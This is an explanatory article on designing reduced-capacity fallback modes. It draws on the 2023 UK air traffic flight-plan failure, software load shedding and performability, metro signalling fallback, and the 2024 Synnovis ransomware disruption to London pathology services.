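# Fallback modes designed to run below automated capacity

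## What is a reduced-capacity fallback?

On 28 August 2023, the computers that process flight plans for UK airspace shut down. The planned response to such a failure was for staff to type in the data by hand, which reduced the processing rate from about 800 plans an hour to about 60.

A *fallback mode* is a planned way of operating by different means after the normal system fails. For example, a hospital may keep paper charts ready in case its computers fail. A *reduced-capacity mode* is a fallback mode designed to deliver less than the normal system. When the normal system fails, the operator must both switch to the fallback and reduce demand to what it can handle.

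UK air traffic control is a convenient example of the parts of a reduced-capacity fallback, because two long public reports describe its 2023 failure. An independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, wrote the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS, the company that controls flights crossing UK airspace, wrote the other, an incident report.

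*Manual capacity* is the work that trained staff can safely complete per hour without the automated system. NATS had seven terminals for typing in flight data at its Swanwick centre in Hampshire, and each could handle roughly one flight plan every seven minutes. Its Prestwick centre in Scotland also had terminals, but staff there were not trained to enter complete plans.

The *fallback ratio* is fallback capacity divided by normal demand. A fallback that handles 60 plans an hour has a ratio of 8% against a typical busy rate of 750, and under 7% against the peak rate of 900. If traffic grows and the number of terminals stays the same, the ratio falls without anyone deciding to lower it.

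The *service floor* is the lowest level of service that an operator, its users or its regulator accept during a failure. Someone has to decide on it, and it may differ from manual capacity, which depends on staff and equipment. The CAA panel explains that NATS had sized its terminals and trained staff for the routine task of correcting the few flight plans that the automated system rejects. Typing was the planned fallback, and everyone involved could have known that it would be slow. But the panel's account gives no sign that anybody had chosen 60 plans an hour as an acceptable level of service for the country.

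### The usual order of defences

Operators generally start with the defences that preserve the most service. The first is *redundancy*, which means having spare equipment that takes over the same task at full capacity. NATS ran two copies of its flight-plan processor, FPRSA-R, in separate rooms, each with its own power supply and data feed. If the power failed in one room, the other copy would take over and the controllers would carry on as before.

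This kind of redundancy is vulnerable to what engineers call a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables both the main system and its backup. Both copies ran the same software on the same type of hardware. On 28 August the main copy received a flight plan it could not process and shut down. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

A simpler automated system may take over if the spare equipment also fails. *Minimum Operating Network Concept and Design Criteria*, from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, describes one for navigation. The plan lets states retire some of their older communications, navigation and surveillance equipment while keeping enough for services to continue if satellite navigation fails. According to the document, the remaining network "may not guarantee full business continuity"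 or capacity. UK flight planning had no such intermediate system. Once both copies of FPRSA-R had stopped, only manual processes remained, which is why the drop was so steep.

The next defence is manual work at reduced volume. In August 2023 staff typed flight data directly into the National Airspace System (NAS), the computer that supplies controllers' workstations. NAS itself kept running, so staff had to replace only one step in the process. To keep traffic within what they could enter by hand, NATS asked for *flow restrictions*, which limit how many aircraft may enter an airspace per hour, mainly by delaying departures. In a smaller case in June 2023, a local network failed and staff had to coordinate with other centres by hand. NATS attributed 12,395 minutes of delay to the incident.

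The last resort is a *safe stop*, in which a system halts in a state that harms nobody. FPRSA-R made a safe stop that morning when it disconnected from NAS. It was programmed to do this when it met data it could not reconcile, so that no controller would receive a false route. A component can therefore stop safely at the start of an incident while the service around it continues by other means. Stopping the whole service is much harder, because aircraft already in the air need a controller until they land, even if the airspace is closed. NATS kept UK airspace open throughout.

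### Why spare equipment aims at full service and manual work does not

The CAA's *Proposals to take forward the NATS Independent Enquiry recommendations* (2017) treats redundancy as a preventive measure. Redundancy extends normal operations, so staff keep using their standard procedures even though something has broken. Response and recovery begin only when redundancy fails to contain a failure. Redundancy naturally aims for full service, since a second copy of a program runs as fast as the original and costs little more to run at full speed than at half.

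Manual capacity is harder to scale than automated capacity. The CAA panel pressed NATS on why it had not built up its manual capacity. NATS replied that reaching 80% of the automated rate would take about 200 extra staff, working a round-the-clock roster for the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75m a year. It added that manual entry on that scale would raise the error rate and create an unacceptable safety risk. The workload would also grow during a failure, because airlines change their plans to avoid the disruption and staff must type in each change.

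The panel put the likely total cost of the August failure at £75m to £100m, enough to fund the extra roster for seven to nine years. FPRSA-R had run for almost five years before it caused any delay. If failures like this one came every five years and the extra typists averted most of the loss, the roster would pay for itself. Both conditions are doubtful. A single failure does not establish a rate, and NATS has since corrected this fault. Still, on cost alone, the case is closer than NATS's word "disproportionate" suggests. The case against the roster therefore depends more on the claim about errors, and the panel's summary of that claim includes no error rate for typed plans.

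The panel accepted NATS's conclusion on safety and cost grounds. But it did not accept that the existing arrangement was the best available, and it recommended that NATS look for improvements short of a near-complete manual replacement.

Another way to close the gap in redundancy is to give the backup different software. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. It told the panel that the main obstacle to doing the same for flight-plan processing was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic provider that had done it.

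Manual work covers the failures that duplicate computers cannot, because a person at a keyboard does not run the faulty code. In exchange for this independence, the operator accepts a low volume of work. The tradeoff looks reasonable where failures are rare and short, but worse the longer they last.

### The safety floor and the service floor

An operator also has a *safety floor*, the level of safety it must maintain whatever has failed. Under UK law, NATS has what the CAA describes as an "absolute duty to maintain a safe system" and a "more flexible duty" to take all reasonable steps to meet demand. Delay can therefore be lawful during a failure, as long as the service stays safe.

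Aviation specialists use the related term "degraded mode" for failures less severe than the loss of an entire control centre. According to *Degraded Modes of Operation*, an article from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, such modes should not jeopardise safety, provided their risks have been properly assessed. The assessment matters because, in practice, a degraded mode is usually kept safe by limiting how much work goes through it.

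In flight planning, for example, NAS stores flight data for the next four hours. This is a *buffer*, meaning stored data, stock or time that lets service continue for a while after a failure. The data starts going out of date immediately, because aircraft change speed, route and level and the automated updates have stopped. Staff therefore spend most of their typing on flights already in the air. NATS estimates that after about two hours they can no longer keep up with the changes, however much stored data remains.

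If NATS let traffic continue at the normal rate, with 800 plans arriving each hour and 60 going through, the backlog would grow by 740 an hour. Pilots would begin calling controllers who had no data on their flights, and each controller would have to enter the missing details while keeping other aircraft apart. Staff can't quickly increase the number of plans they enter by hand. They can only reduce the number of aircraft, so they do that until the data keeps up, which maintains the minimum level of safety.

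There is good but limited evidence that this worked on the day. NATS examined radar records, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety event caused by the failure. The independent panel knew of no reported safety occurrence that resulted directly from it. But one day without an incident cannot establish a low accident rate, because serious incidents are rare on ordinary days too.

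The operator cannot restrict all demand. Flow restrictions hold back only aircraft that have not yet taken off, and only at airports in Europe and neighbouring regions. They cannot stop a flight already crossing the Atlantic from arriving. Manual capacity must at least cover the traffic that nobody can refuse, so the safety floor also sets a minimum capacity for the fallback.

The separation is also clearer in aviation than elsewhere. An aircraft waiting at the gate is safe, though its passengers lose time and money. The CAA estimated that the August failure affected more than 700,000 people, many of them for days, which is a serious harm but a different kind from a collision. A hospital that turns patients away may injure them. Where refusing service is dangerous, part of the service floor belongs to the safety floor, and the operator can cut much less volume.

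### How the CAA and ISO define the accepted level

Disruptions in December 2013 and December 2014 caused about 137,000 and 15,000 minutes of delay. The CAA found it hard to judge whether NATS had complied with its licence, because it had no formal view of how much disruption was acceptable. An independent enquiry recommended that the two organisations agree on definitions for their terms, and the CAA published these in 2017.

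*Business continuity*, the broadest of these terms, is the capability of an air traffic provider to keep delivering its services "at a pre-agreed level of service following a disruptive event". It includes both resilience and contingency. *Resilience* is the capability of the provider's assets, networks, people and procedures to anticipate, prevent, absorb and adapt to such an event, and to recover safely and rapidly. Any loss of service should stay in line with "pre-agreed performance standards". *Contingency*, which is narrower here than in ordinary speech, means resuming work from an alternative site after a catastrophe, "within a defined time period and at pre-defined levels".

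If NATS lost either Swanwick or Prestwick, it planned to have alternative facilities running within 48 hours and reaching 85% of the lost centre's capacity within 10 days of continuous use. When flight-plan processing failed, only 8% was available. Losing a building would presumably leave the automated methods available elsewhere, and NATS would have days to build up capacity, whereas losing the processor removed the automated method within seconds. A single organisation can therefore have several fallback ratios, and each is of little use unless the failure it applies to is clear.

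The phrase "pre-agreed" in these definitions implies that service will fall and that the parties should settle beforehand how far. The 2017 document gives no hourly number of flights for this level of service, and the CAA deliberately avoided rigid targets that might conflict with NATS's safety duties. When the CAA consulted on putting a resilience plan into the licence, NERL (2018), the NATS subsidiary that holds the licence, stressed that the standard for normal operations was "necessarily different" from the pre-agreed standards. CAA (2018) then made the plan a licence requirement.

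General business standards contain much the same idea. ISO 22301, the business continuity standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), is meant for organisations that need to keep delivering "at an acceptable predefined capacity during a disruption". This wording allows the capacity to be lower than normal.

ISO calls the lower limit the *minimum business continuity objective*. The 2012 edition of ISO 22301, quoted in BCMpedia's *Minimum Business Continuity Objective (MBCO)*, defined it as the minimum level of services or products acceptable to an organisation "to achieve its business objectives during a disruption". The definition is now in ISO's companion vocabulary, ISO 22300. The 2021 version, which the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary reproduces, used the phrase "capacity or level" for the minimum and still referred to business objectives.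 ISO (2025) shortened the definition to the "minimum level of product or services that is acceptable to an organization".

In every version, the organisation decides what is acceptable. That may be enough for a firm whose customers can go elsewhere. But airlines and passengers over the UK have no alternative en-route controller, and they bore most of the cost in August 2023. A service floor, as used here, must therefore be acceptable to users and regulators as well as to the operator. The CAA's "pre-agreed" is closer to this meaning than ISO's wording.

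All of these definitions rest on the assumption that a lesser version of the service exists, as it does in flight planning. NATS staff did most of this processing by hand in the late 1990s, and in 2023 their successors could still do it at a fraction of the speed. How low may a service floor be, and does the answer still hold when the normal system is a trained model whose work no person can match at any speed?

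## How is a reduced-capacity mode designed?

Before a failure, an operator that plans to run at a small fraction of normal capacity must decide when to switch modes, how long its stored data or stock will last, how to cut demand, whom to serve first and how to return to normal. These choices depend on each other. For example, an operator whose stored data or stock will run out quickly has to switch early.

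### When to switch

An operator that cuts demand as soon as a system fails risks delaying hundreds of flights unnecessarily, because engineers may fix the fault in ten minutes.

On 28 August 2023, UK flight-plan processing stopped at 08:32. Engineers told the air traffic supervisor at Swanwick about the failure at 09:23. At 10:00 the supervisors agreed which limits they would impose if no repair came within a "suitable timeframe", and UK-wide limits took effect at 11:00. NATS later found that its escalation procedures made little reference to time. The decision to escalate could therefore depend on one person's sense of how long the repair would take and how much risk to accept.

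NATS also points out that nobody can accurately predict how long a fault will take to fix if they have never seen it before. That is a good argument for a trigger that needs no prediction, even though it would sometimes delay flights needlessly. For example, the plan might state that limits begin once processing has been down for an hour, unless engineers are already testing a repair.

Large computer services need a trigger that works within seconds, so their engineers have to choose a measurement for software to act on. Uber's *From static rate limiting to intelligent load management* explains that limits on requests per second often act too early or too late, because some requests take far more work than others. Uber's engineers prefer to count the operations in progress. By Little's law, this count equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time each operation takes. A database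 that completes 1,000 operations a second, each taking 0.05 seconds, has 50 in progress. If each operation slows to 0.5 seconds and the rate stays the same, the count rises to 500, showing a slowdown that would not appear in the rate alone.

The equivalent in flight planning would be the number of plans and changes waiting to be typed in. A rising number would show that staff were falling behind, even if no one knew when the system would be repaired.

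### How long the buffer lasts

A buffer gives the operator time to attempt a repair before users notice anything, though less than its full length. NATS found afterwards that its staff disagreed about how much time the four-hour store of flight data gave them. Some expected to impose limits only towards the end of the four hours, while air traffic staff planned to impose them much earlier.

The air traffic staff were right, because much of the work that will arrive when the buffer runs out is already on its way. Many flights take off several hours before they reach the UK, and nobody can recall them. If the buffer lasts *B* hours and work takes *L* hours to arrive after setting off, the operator must cut demand no later than *B* − *L* hours after the failure. With a four-hour buffer and two-hour flights, the deadline is two hours after the failure.

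If the operator waited until the buffer was empty, aircraft that had departed in the previous two hours would keep arriving at the normal rate of 750 an hour, for a total of 1,500. Assuming one plan per flight, staff typing 60 plans an hour could enter 120 in that time. The other 1,380 aircraft would reach controllers who had no data on them. On the day, NATS published its limits just after two hours had passed.

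NATS sees little or no benefit in a bigger store, since the extra data would go out of date too. A store is useful only while its contents are correct. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), by Amazon Web Services engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes a store whose contents last longer than flight data, which can go out of date when an aircraft changes course. Amazon sends security credentials to its servers in advance, and they remain valid for many hours. If the mechanism that sends them breaks, the servers carry on with the credentials they already have.

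### How to cut demand

It is best to stop excess work before it enters the system, as flow restrictions do for air traffic. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly recommends dropping a fraction of traffic upstream once total load exceeds total capacity.

NATS first set a limit of 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand, then cut it to 60 at 12:30, as the four-hour store of data ran out, and to 30 at 13:00. The first limit could be high because controllers still had reliable stored data on many aircraft. By the end, neighbouring control centres were sending more and more messages about aircraft due in UK airspace, normally within 30 to 40 minutes. Staff had to type these in before anything else, which left less time for new flights. The limit on new demand should therefore be manual capacity minus the capacity needed for updates to existing work.

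(Flights and flight plans are different units. If 360 flights an hour was 75% of demand, NATS expected about 480 flights an hour, well below the 750 plans of a typical busy hour. Amended plans probably explain part of the gap.)

NATS also considered a set of local limits that would have let through a similar number of flights. It chose UK-wide limits instead because its staff judged that so many separate limits would be extremely difficult to apply and monitor.

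In *load shedding*, a server rejects some requests so that it can answer the others in time. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,500. If it accepts them all, the queue grows by 500 every second and requests wait longer and longer. Soon the wait exceeds the time limit set in the users' software, and the server is working on requests that have already timed out.

*Using load shedding to avoid overload*, by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek, distinguishes *throughput*, the total number of requests sent to a server, from *goodput*, the number it answers correctly and early enough to be useful. In the example, goodput could fall towards zero while the server runs at full capacity. If the server immediately rejected 500 requests a second, goodput would stay close to 1,000, falling slightly short because rejecting a request also takes some work.

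Overload can also make itself worse. Software often repeats a request that has timed out, and Yanacek warns that the repeats multiply when one service calls another. If a request passes through three layers and each layer tries three times, one request at the top can become 27 at the bottom. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that overload can also spread from one copy of a service to the others, because the remaining copies take on the load of a failed one. If ten servers each run at 95% of capacity and one fails, the other nine would each have to run at almost 106%. Demand that looks only slightly too high can therefore bring down the whole service unless the operator reduces it quickly.

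Another way to fit demand to capacity is to do less work on each item, which engineers call *graceful degradation*. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search, which prioritises results from higher-ranked pages under heavy load. This may make the results less accurate, so Search recomputes them when the load falls. Graceful degradation serves more users than load shedding would, but it only works if a rougher answer is still useful. Flight planning can make little use of it because controllers need accurate data on every aircraft they handle.

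### Who goes first

When demand exceeds capacity, the operator has to make some users wait, and safety partly determines the order. NATS gave priority to data on the aircraft closest to UK airspace, because those aircraft would arrive whether or not anyone had typed in their details.

Yanacek recommends much the same order for computers. If a task needs separate requests to start and finish it, the server should favour the finishing requests, or users will start tasks they cannot complete. It should also discard requests whose senders have stopped waiting. He gives the highest priority to answering the load balancer, the device that shares work among servers, when it checks that a server is running. A server that answers too late receives no new work for a while and sits idle, so the service loses capacity when it is most needed. The human equivalent would be to protect the time of the engineers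 making the repair. NATS was concerned that calling in the supplier would interrupt the engineers' work, since they would have to brief it.

Other priorities depend on how valuable each request is. Yanacek suggests that a person loading a shopping page should usually come before a program indexing the site. He also warns against letting each part of a large system set its own priorities, since one part may then accept a request that another rejects, wasting the work already done. Amazon tries to make these choices in the service that first receives the request.

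A fixed order can't cover every case, so NATS staff also used their judgement. They kept a list of aircraft ready to depart, compared it with controllers' current workload and exempted flights that controllers could safely handle. They exempted 365 flights between 10:00 and 16:09, an average of about 60 an hour. That equals the published limit for the half hour after 12:30, although NATS doesn't break the exemptions down by time and many may have come earlier. The CAA panel described exemptions as "very much the exception" and stressed that the limits still cut capacity severely. Even so, the published limits alone understate how many flights the mode handled.

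### How long recovery takes

Any demand that the operator neither serves nor cancels will still be waiting when the system returns. Let *d* be normal demand per hour, *m* manual capacity per hour, *a* automated capacity per hour and *T* the length of the outage in hours. During the outage the backlog grows by *d* − *m* every hour, so by the end:

unmet work = (*d* − *m*)*T*

After the repair, new work keeps arriving at rate *d*. Only the spare capacity, *a* − *d*, is available for the backlog. The time needed to clear it is therefore:

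recovery time = (*d* − *m*)*T* / (*a* − *d*)

With round numbers from UK flight planning (*d* = 750, *m* = 60, *a* = 900 and *T* = 6), the backlog grows by 690 plans an hour and reaches 4,140. Spare capacity after the repair is 150 plans an hour, so recovery takes 27.6 hours, more than four times as long as the outage. If plans are processed in the order they arrived, a plan filed at the moment of repair waits 4.6 hours, and one filed twelve hours later still waits 2.6 hours.

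The table shows how the result changes when one number changes at a time.

| Case | Plans left to clear | Hours to clear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Illustration above | 4,140 | 27.6 |
| Manual capacity doubles to 120 | 3,780 | 25.2 |
| Automated capacity rises to 1,050 | 4,140 | 13.8 |
| Outage lasts 3 hours | 2,070 | 13.8 |
| Airlines cancel half the backlog | 2,070 | 13.8 |

Doubling the number of plans that staff can type shortens recovery by only 2.4 hours. Doubling the normal system's spare capacity halves the recovery time, as does halving the length of the outage. An operator that wants a faster recovery should therefore look first at repair times and at how close to capacity it normally runs. Extra manual capacity is still useful because it lets staff serve more people during the outage.

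The illustration leaves out the buffer. If stored data covered the first two hours completely, the backlog would build for only four hours, and 2,760 plans would take 18.4 hours to clear. The illustration also leaves out lower demand at night. If demand fell to 300 plans an hour, spare capacity would rise to 600 and the full 4,140 would clear in 6.9 hours, provided that airports and crews could work through the night. Ageing data would make the backlog larger, because staff who must correct old entries have less time for new ones, so *m* falls as the outage continues. The 900 is also only the rate at peak periods. The processor might go faster, but runways or controllers might then set a lower limit.

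Cancelling flights helps the air traffic operator recover faster, but the passengers still need to travel. On the evening of 28 August, NATS had spare capacity. At 20:30 it expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, compared with about 20 normally. Airlines and airports had already changed their plans because nobody could tell them when the limits would end. Passengers on cancelled or delayed flights waited for seats for the rest of the week, and how long they waited depended on seat availability, which NATS could not control.

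The return to normal needs its own plan. NATS restarted automatic processing at 14:27, began easing the limits at 15:24, replaced the strictest UK-wide limits with local ones at 16:10 and lifted the last limits at 18:03. Easing in stages avoids a sudden rush of delayed traffic.

In computing, the operator must also choose carefully the signal that ends the restriction. Yanacek describes services that add servers automatically when processors become busy. If load shedding keeps processor use below the level that triggers this, the extra servers may never start, and the service will keep turning away users it could have added capacity to serve. The operator should therefore decide when to leave a reduced mode using a measurement that the restriction doesn't lower, such as the number of users turned away.

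### How to score partial service

A recovery time describes a single outage. To compare designs, an operator also needs to know how likely each level of service is. In 1978, the American computer scientist John Meyer published a framework for expressing this, which he called *performability*, and he refined it in 1980.

Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, traces the idea to aircraft control computers that two laboratories were developing for NASA. These computers could drop tasks, starting with the least critical, when faults left them short of processing power. Engineers at the time had separate measures for how well a working system performed and how likely it was to keep working. Neither covered a computer that had lost some parts but was still flying the aircraft, and Meyer thought "up" and "down" were too coarse to describe such a system.

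To measure performability, the analyst chooses a period of use and defines a quantity *Y* for what the system accomplishes in that period. The performability for any set of levels *B* is then the probability that *Y* falls within it:

Perf(*B*) = P(*Y* ∈ *B*)

If *B* contains every level at or above the service floor, the formula gives the probability that the operator meets its floor.

Take a period of one hour and let *Y* be the number of flight plans processed. Assume that the system stays in one state for the whole hour, with these invented probabilities:

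| State | Probability | Plans processed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automated processing | 0.990 | 750 |
| Manual entry | 0.009 | 60 |
| No processing | 0.001 | 0 |

The average is 0.990 × 750 + 0.009 × 60, or 743.04 plans an hour. Without the manual mode, the system would process nothing in 1% of hours and the average would be 742.5, so manual entry adds only about half a plan an hour. But it also raises the probability of processing at least 60 plans in an hour from 0.990 to 0.999. This cuts the chance of a complete stop by a factor of ten, which matters more to an operator with aircraft in the air than the change in the average.

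Meyer originally assigned a worth to each level of accomplishment and measured a system's overall "effectiveness". In late 1976 he decided to separate the levels from their worth. Engineers can then estimate how often each level will occur without having to decide what an outcome such as a cancelled holiday is worth.

The probabilities are hard to estimate because the single failure of the UK flight-plan processor provides very little evidence. An hourly score also doesn't show how the bad hours are grouped. One percent of a year is about 88 hours. If those hours were spread over 44 separate two-hour failures, UK flight planning's buffer might absorb most of them, but a single 88-hour failure would be a national crisis. Meyer's definition can account for this if the analyst chooses a longer period, but this makes the model more complicated.

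### The case against rarely used fallbacks

Many software engineers would question using fallbacks at all. Gabrielson reports that Amazon almost never uses them in its distributed systems, services that run across many machines. It prefers *failover*, switching to a redundant copy. Fallbacks are hard to test because engineers can't easily recreate the conditions of a real failure. A bug may go unnoticed for years, and by the time the fallback runs, the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works.

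His main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The retail website had begun showing delivery times for every product, and the database that held them couldn't keep up with the traffic. Engineers added a cache, a store of recent answers, to each web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the entire website and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

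The example is a strong argument against this fallback, but a weaker one against reduced-capacity modes. Amazon's engineers had built the cache because they knew the database couldn't handle normal demand, yet the fallback sent that demand to the database anyway. A reduced-capacity mode would have let through only as many queries as the database could answer and left the delivery times off the other pages.

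Cutting demand has its own risks, however, and an untried demand limit is one more rarely used path that could fail. Google's reliability engineers describe a YouTube outage in which a risky load-shedding procedure failed to fix the problem and instead set off a cascading failure.

The UK failure offers some support for Gabrielson too, because it exposed two faults in parts of the recovery process that nobody had needed before. When NATS's engineers tested their monitoring tool in 2018, they didn't consider what would happen if both copies of the flight-plan processor had stopped. In August 2023 they found that the tool couldn't control either copy in that state, though they found another way in without losing time. They then restarted a server that lacked the password database, so it couldn't verify an engineer's correct password. NATS says this partly caused a 26-minute delay.

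It is harder to judge how far the argument applies beyond Amazon. Gabrielson draws on long experience, but he describes only one outage in detail and doesn't count the fallbacks that worked. Engineers rarely investigate a successful fallback, so they are likely to remember the failures.

Gabrielson's alternatives also depend on having a second system as good as the first, or a main system so reliable that it hardly needs a backup. NATS could only fall back on typing once both copies of its processor had stopped. Gabrielson accepts that such cases exist, and writes that staff with whiteboards are "necessary" when an airport's display boards fail, even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep up to date.

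If an operator can't avoid having a fallback, he recommends using it as often as possible in normal service. In software, both methods can run all the time, with the system choosing between their answers at random. A manual mode with a fallback ratio of 8% can't share the work equally, but it could take a small, steady share. Thirty plans an hour would be 4% of normal demand and use half the typing capacity. NATS already does some of this by routinely correcting rejected plans, which keeps the terminals working and would reveal a broken procedure within hours.

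Light daily use won't show what happens when every terminal is busy for six hours and changes arrive faster than staff can type, so the mode also needs an overload test. Yanacek advises engineers to load a service well past its breaking point, and to assume that any service they haven't tested this way will fail in the worst possible way. Another Amazon engineer, Marc Brooker (2025), complains in *Good Performance for Bad Days* that performance evaluation specialists focus too much on speed and throughput when all is well, and too little on overload. An overload test of a manual mode would give trained staff more plans than they can enter and measure how many they complete correctly each hour. The operator could then use the result to set its demand limit.

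## How do railways, hospitals and payment systems run at reduced capacity?

Air traffic control can cut demand by holding aircraft safely on the ground, but other services have to use other methods. A metro can fall back on a slower method of detecting trains, and a hospital can send patients and samples elsewhere. A payment system can settle a few vital payments and queue the rest.

### Railways: a slower way to detect trains

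A railway's capacity depends on how closely one train can safely follow another. Traditional signalling divides the track into fixed sections and allows only one train in each at a time. This wastes space, because a train that has nearly left a long section still blocks all of it.

Many metros now use *communications-based train control* (CBTC), which removes most of this waste. Each train calculates its position and reports it by radio about every second. A central computer then sends each train a limit on how far it may go, set a safety margin behind the last reported position of the train ahead. Onboard equipment calculates the braking distance and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop before that limit.

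If the radio or the central computer fails, the position reports stop and the trains stop too. Many lines therefore keep a second detection layer, because staff need another way to find out which track is empty before they can move the trains again. A *track circuit* runs a current through the rails, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, which marks the section as occupied. An *axle counter* counts the wheels entering and leaving a section, which is clear when the two counts match. Both methods can detect a train whose radio has failed, but they show only that it is somewhere in the section, so the next train has to wait until the whole section is clear.

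In an invented example, a metro runs a train every 120 seconds under radio control, or 30 an hour, and each axle-counter section stretches from one platform to the next. In fallback, a train can't leave until the one ahead has reached the next station (90 seconds), stood at the platform (40) and cleared it (20). Setting the signal and starting the train take another 30 seconds. The interval between trains grows to 180 seconds, which allows 20 trains an hour and gives a fallback ratio of 67%.

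Without the second layer, staff would have to confirm by voice that each section was empty, and drivers would go slowly enough to stop for anything they saw. If the run then took 180 seconds and the confirmation 120, the gap between trains would be six minutes, so the line could run 10 trains an hour, a ratio of 33%.

Shorter sections would let more trains through in fallback but would need more equipment. Engineers therefore set the fallback ratio when they choose the section length, years before any failure.

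Engineers disagree about whether the second layer is worth keeping. It costs money to install, and crews can often maintain it only at night, when no trains are running. It also causes delays, because a faulty axle counter can show an empty section as occupied and hold up trains even though the radio system is working. If the main system has several redundant computers and rarely fails outright, an operator may spend more on the fallback than it saves.

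The main argument for keeping a second layer of train detection is that it helps after smaller failures. A train whose radio breaks disappears from the control system, which must then keep other trains away from anywhere it could be. An axle counter narrows that area to one section of track. After a full restart, the central computer also has to find every train on the line, and without a second layer staff may have to locate them one by one. This takes longest on driverless lines, where there may be no staff on board to report a train's position. Track circuits can also reveal many broken rails.

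As a compromise, the operator could keep the layer but use fewer, longer sections. Finding a lost train doesn't require short sections, so this would keep much of the recovery benefit at a lower cost. The operator would lose capacity during a long failure, which is reasonable if long failures are rare.

When a railway system fails, staff usually give priority to bringing trains stopped between stations to a platform, because passengers stuck in a tunnel may become ill or try to walk out. Staff then restrict the flow of people into the stations.

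Railway accidents are most likely when staff have to locate trains themselves. On 27 September 2011, a power failure disabled the signalling on part of Shanghai Metro Line 10, and staff began directing trains by telephone. A dispatcher allowed a train to proceed without finding out where the one ahead was. The train ran into the back of it, injuring more than 200 people. Working signalling would have stopped the train despite the dispatcher's mistake.

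A railway can't tell from one accident how much riskier degraded working is. It would need to know what share of its hours it spends in this state and what share of its collisions happen in those hours. If those shares were 0.1% and 5%, an hour of degraded working would be about 50 times as dangerous as a normal one. Collisions on modern metros are so rare that a single operator would struggle to estimate the share that happen during degraded working.

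### Hospitals: paper, priorities and help from elsewhere

A hospital can't stop treating patients, so its fallback has to keep some work going from the first minute.

When a hospital's computers fail, staff switch to prepared paper forms for notes, prescriptions and test requests. They carry the forms between departments, telephone urgent results and later type the records into the restored system. Working this way is slower and makes staff more likely to attach a result to the wrong patient. Hospitals therefore postpone planned work and, in a severe failure, ask ambulance services to take new patients elsewhere (*diversion*).

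Laboratories are especially vulnerable to computer failures. A blood analyser may still work when the laboratory's computers are down, but those computers normally send it the test requests and send the results to the right doctor. Without them, staff have to handle each request and result themselves.

Synnovis tests blood, urine and other specimens for hospitals and general practitioners (GPs) in south-east London. Two large hospital groups, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, own it jointly with SYNLAB, a diagnostics company. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis with ransomware, which locks an organisation's data so the attackers can demand payment.

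The Independent's *Recovery from cyber attack that cancelled thousands of hospital appointments* put the number of blood tests that Synnovis could complete for GPs in six boroughs at 400 a day, compared with 10,000 normally. That is a fallback ratio of 4%, half of what NATS achieved by typing flight plans. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) gives the capacity of all pathology services in the area, along with the work that the two hospital groups postponed:

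| Week in 2024 | Pathology capacity | Planned procedures postponed | Of these, cancer treatments | Hospital appointments postponed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 73 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 29 | 1,301 |
| 17–23 June | 45% | 205 | 24 | 1,300 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 13 | 1,517 |
| 1–7 July | 54% | 100 | 5 | 1,286 |

As capacity rose, the hospitals postponed far fewer procedures. But they postponed more appointments in the fourth week, when more than half of capacity had been restored, than in the first. NHS England doesn't explain why. The hospitals may have given the returning tests to surgical patients first, or they may have had too little notice in the first week to postpone every appointment that depended on a test. The capacity figure alone would have been a poor guide to the effect on outpatients.

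The counts are also rough. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) warned in June that they came from unvalidated management information, and corrected an earlier figure. The weekly counts to 30 June add up to 1,538 procedures, but the running total in the Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024) was 1,391. Later corrections may explain the difference.

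Emergency departments stayed open as normal, and NHS England ringfenced half of the first week's laboratory capacity for the two hospital groups. That left about 5% of normal capacity for everyone else, close to the 4% that GPs received. For most kinds of blood test, the laboratories accepted only the most important GP requests. Emergency departments also suspended the optional HIV and hepatitis tests they had been offering in a trial.

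A hospital has to deal with emergency patients even when its computers are down, just as air traffic controllers have to deal with aircraft already in the air. Routine blood tests ordered by GPs can usually wait, though some would have found something urgent. When a laboratory rations tests, doctors have to judge which patients are seriously ill before they have the test results.

The laboratory couldn't store the excess work either. According to The Independent, Synnovis had to destroy most of the 8,000 blood samples it had received since the attack, and the patients needed new appointments. Blood samples spoil, and each one that does adds a second appointment to the backlog. The recovery formula for flight plans doesn't account for this because it assumes that waiting items stay usable.

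The hospitals also used a simpler method for transfusions. A laboratory normally matches donated blood to the patient, but when this isn't possible, staff can give group O blood without knowing the patient's blood type. This kept transfusions going but used up stock that other hospitals also needed, and the NHS appealed for more group O blood, as the Jersey Evening Post reported. The transfusion laboratories' computers were among the last to return, and the hospitals could issue all blood groups again only after that, according to Healthcare Management's *Most services back on track after cyber attack on London hospitals*.

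Other providers took some of the remaining demand. In the first five weeks, the hospitals diverted between 18 and 46 donated organs a week to other trusts and cancelled one planned transplant. Other laboratories apparently took over testing for GPs in Bexley, Lewisham and Greenwich, since Building Better Healthcare's *August update on NHS cyberattack* (2024) describes this work as returning to Synnovis on 15 August.

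By 22 September, the two hospital groups had postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures, but only 11 in the most recent week, according to a later NHS England *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). A hospital may have to rely for months on a fallback that staff can sustain for a day.

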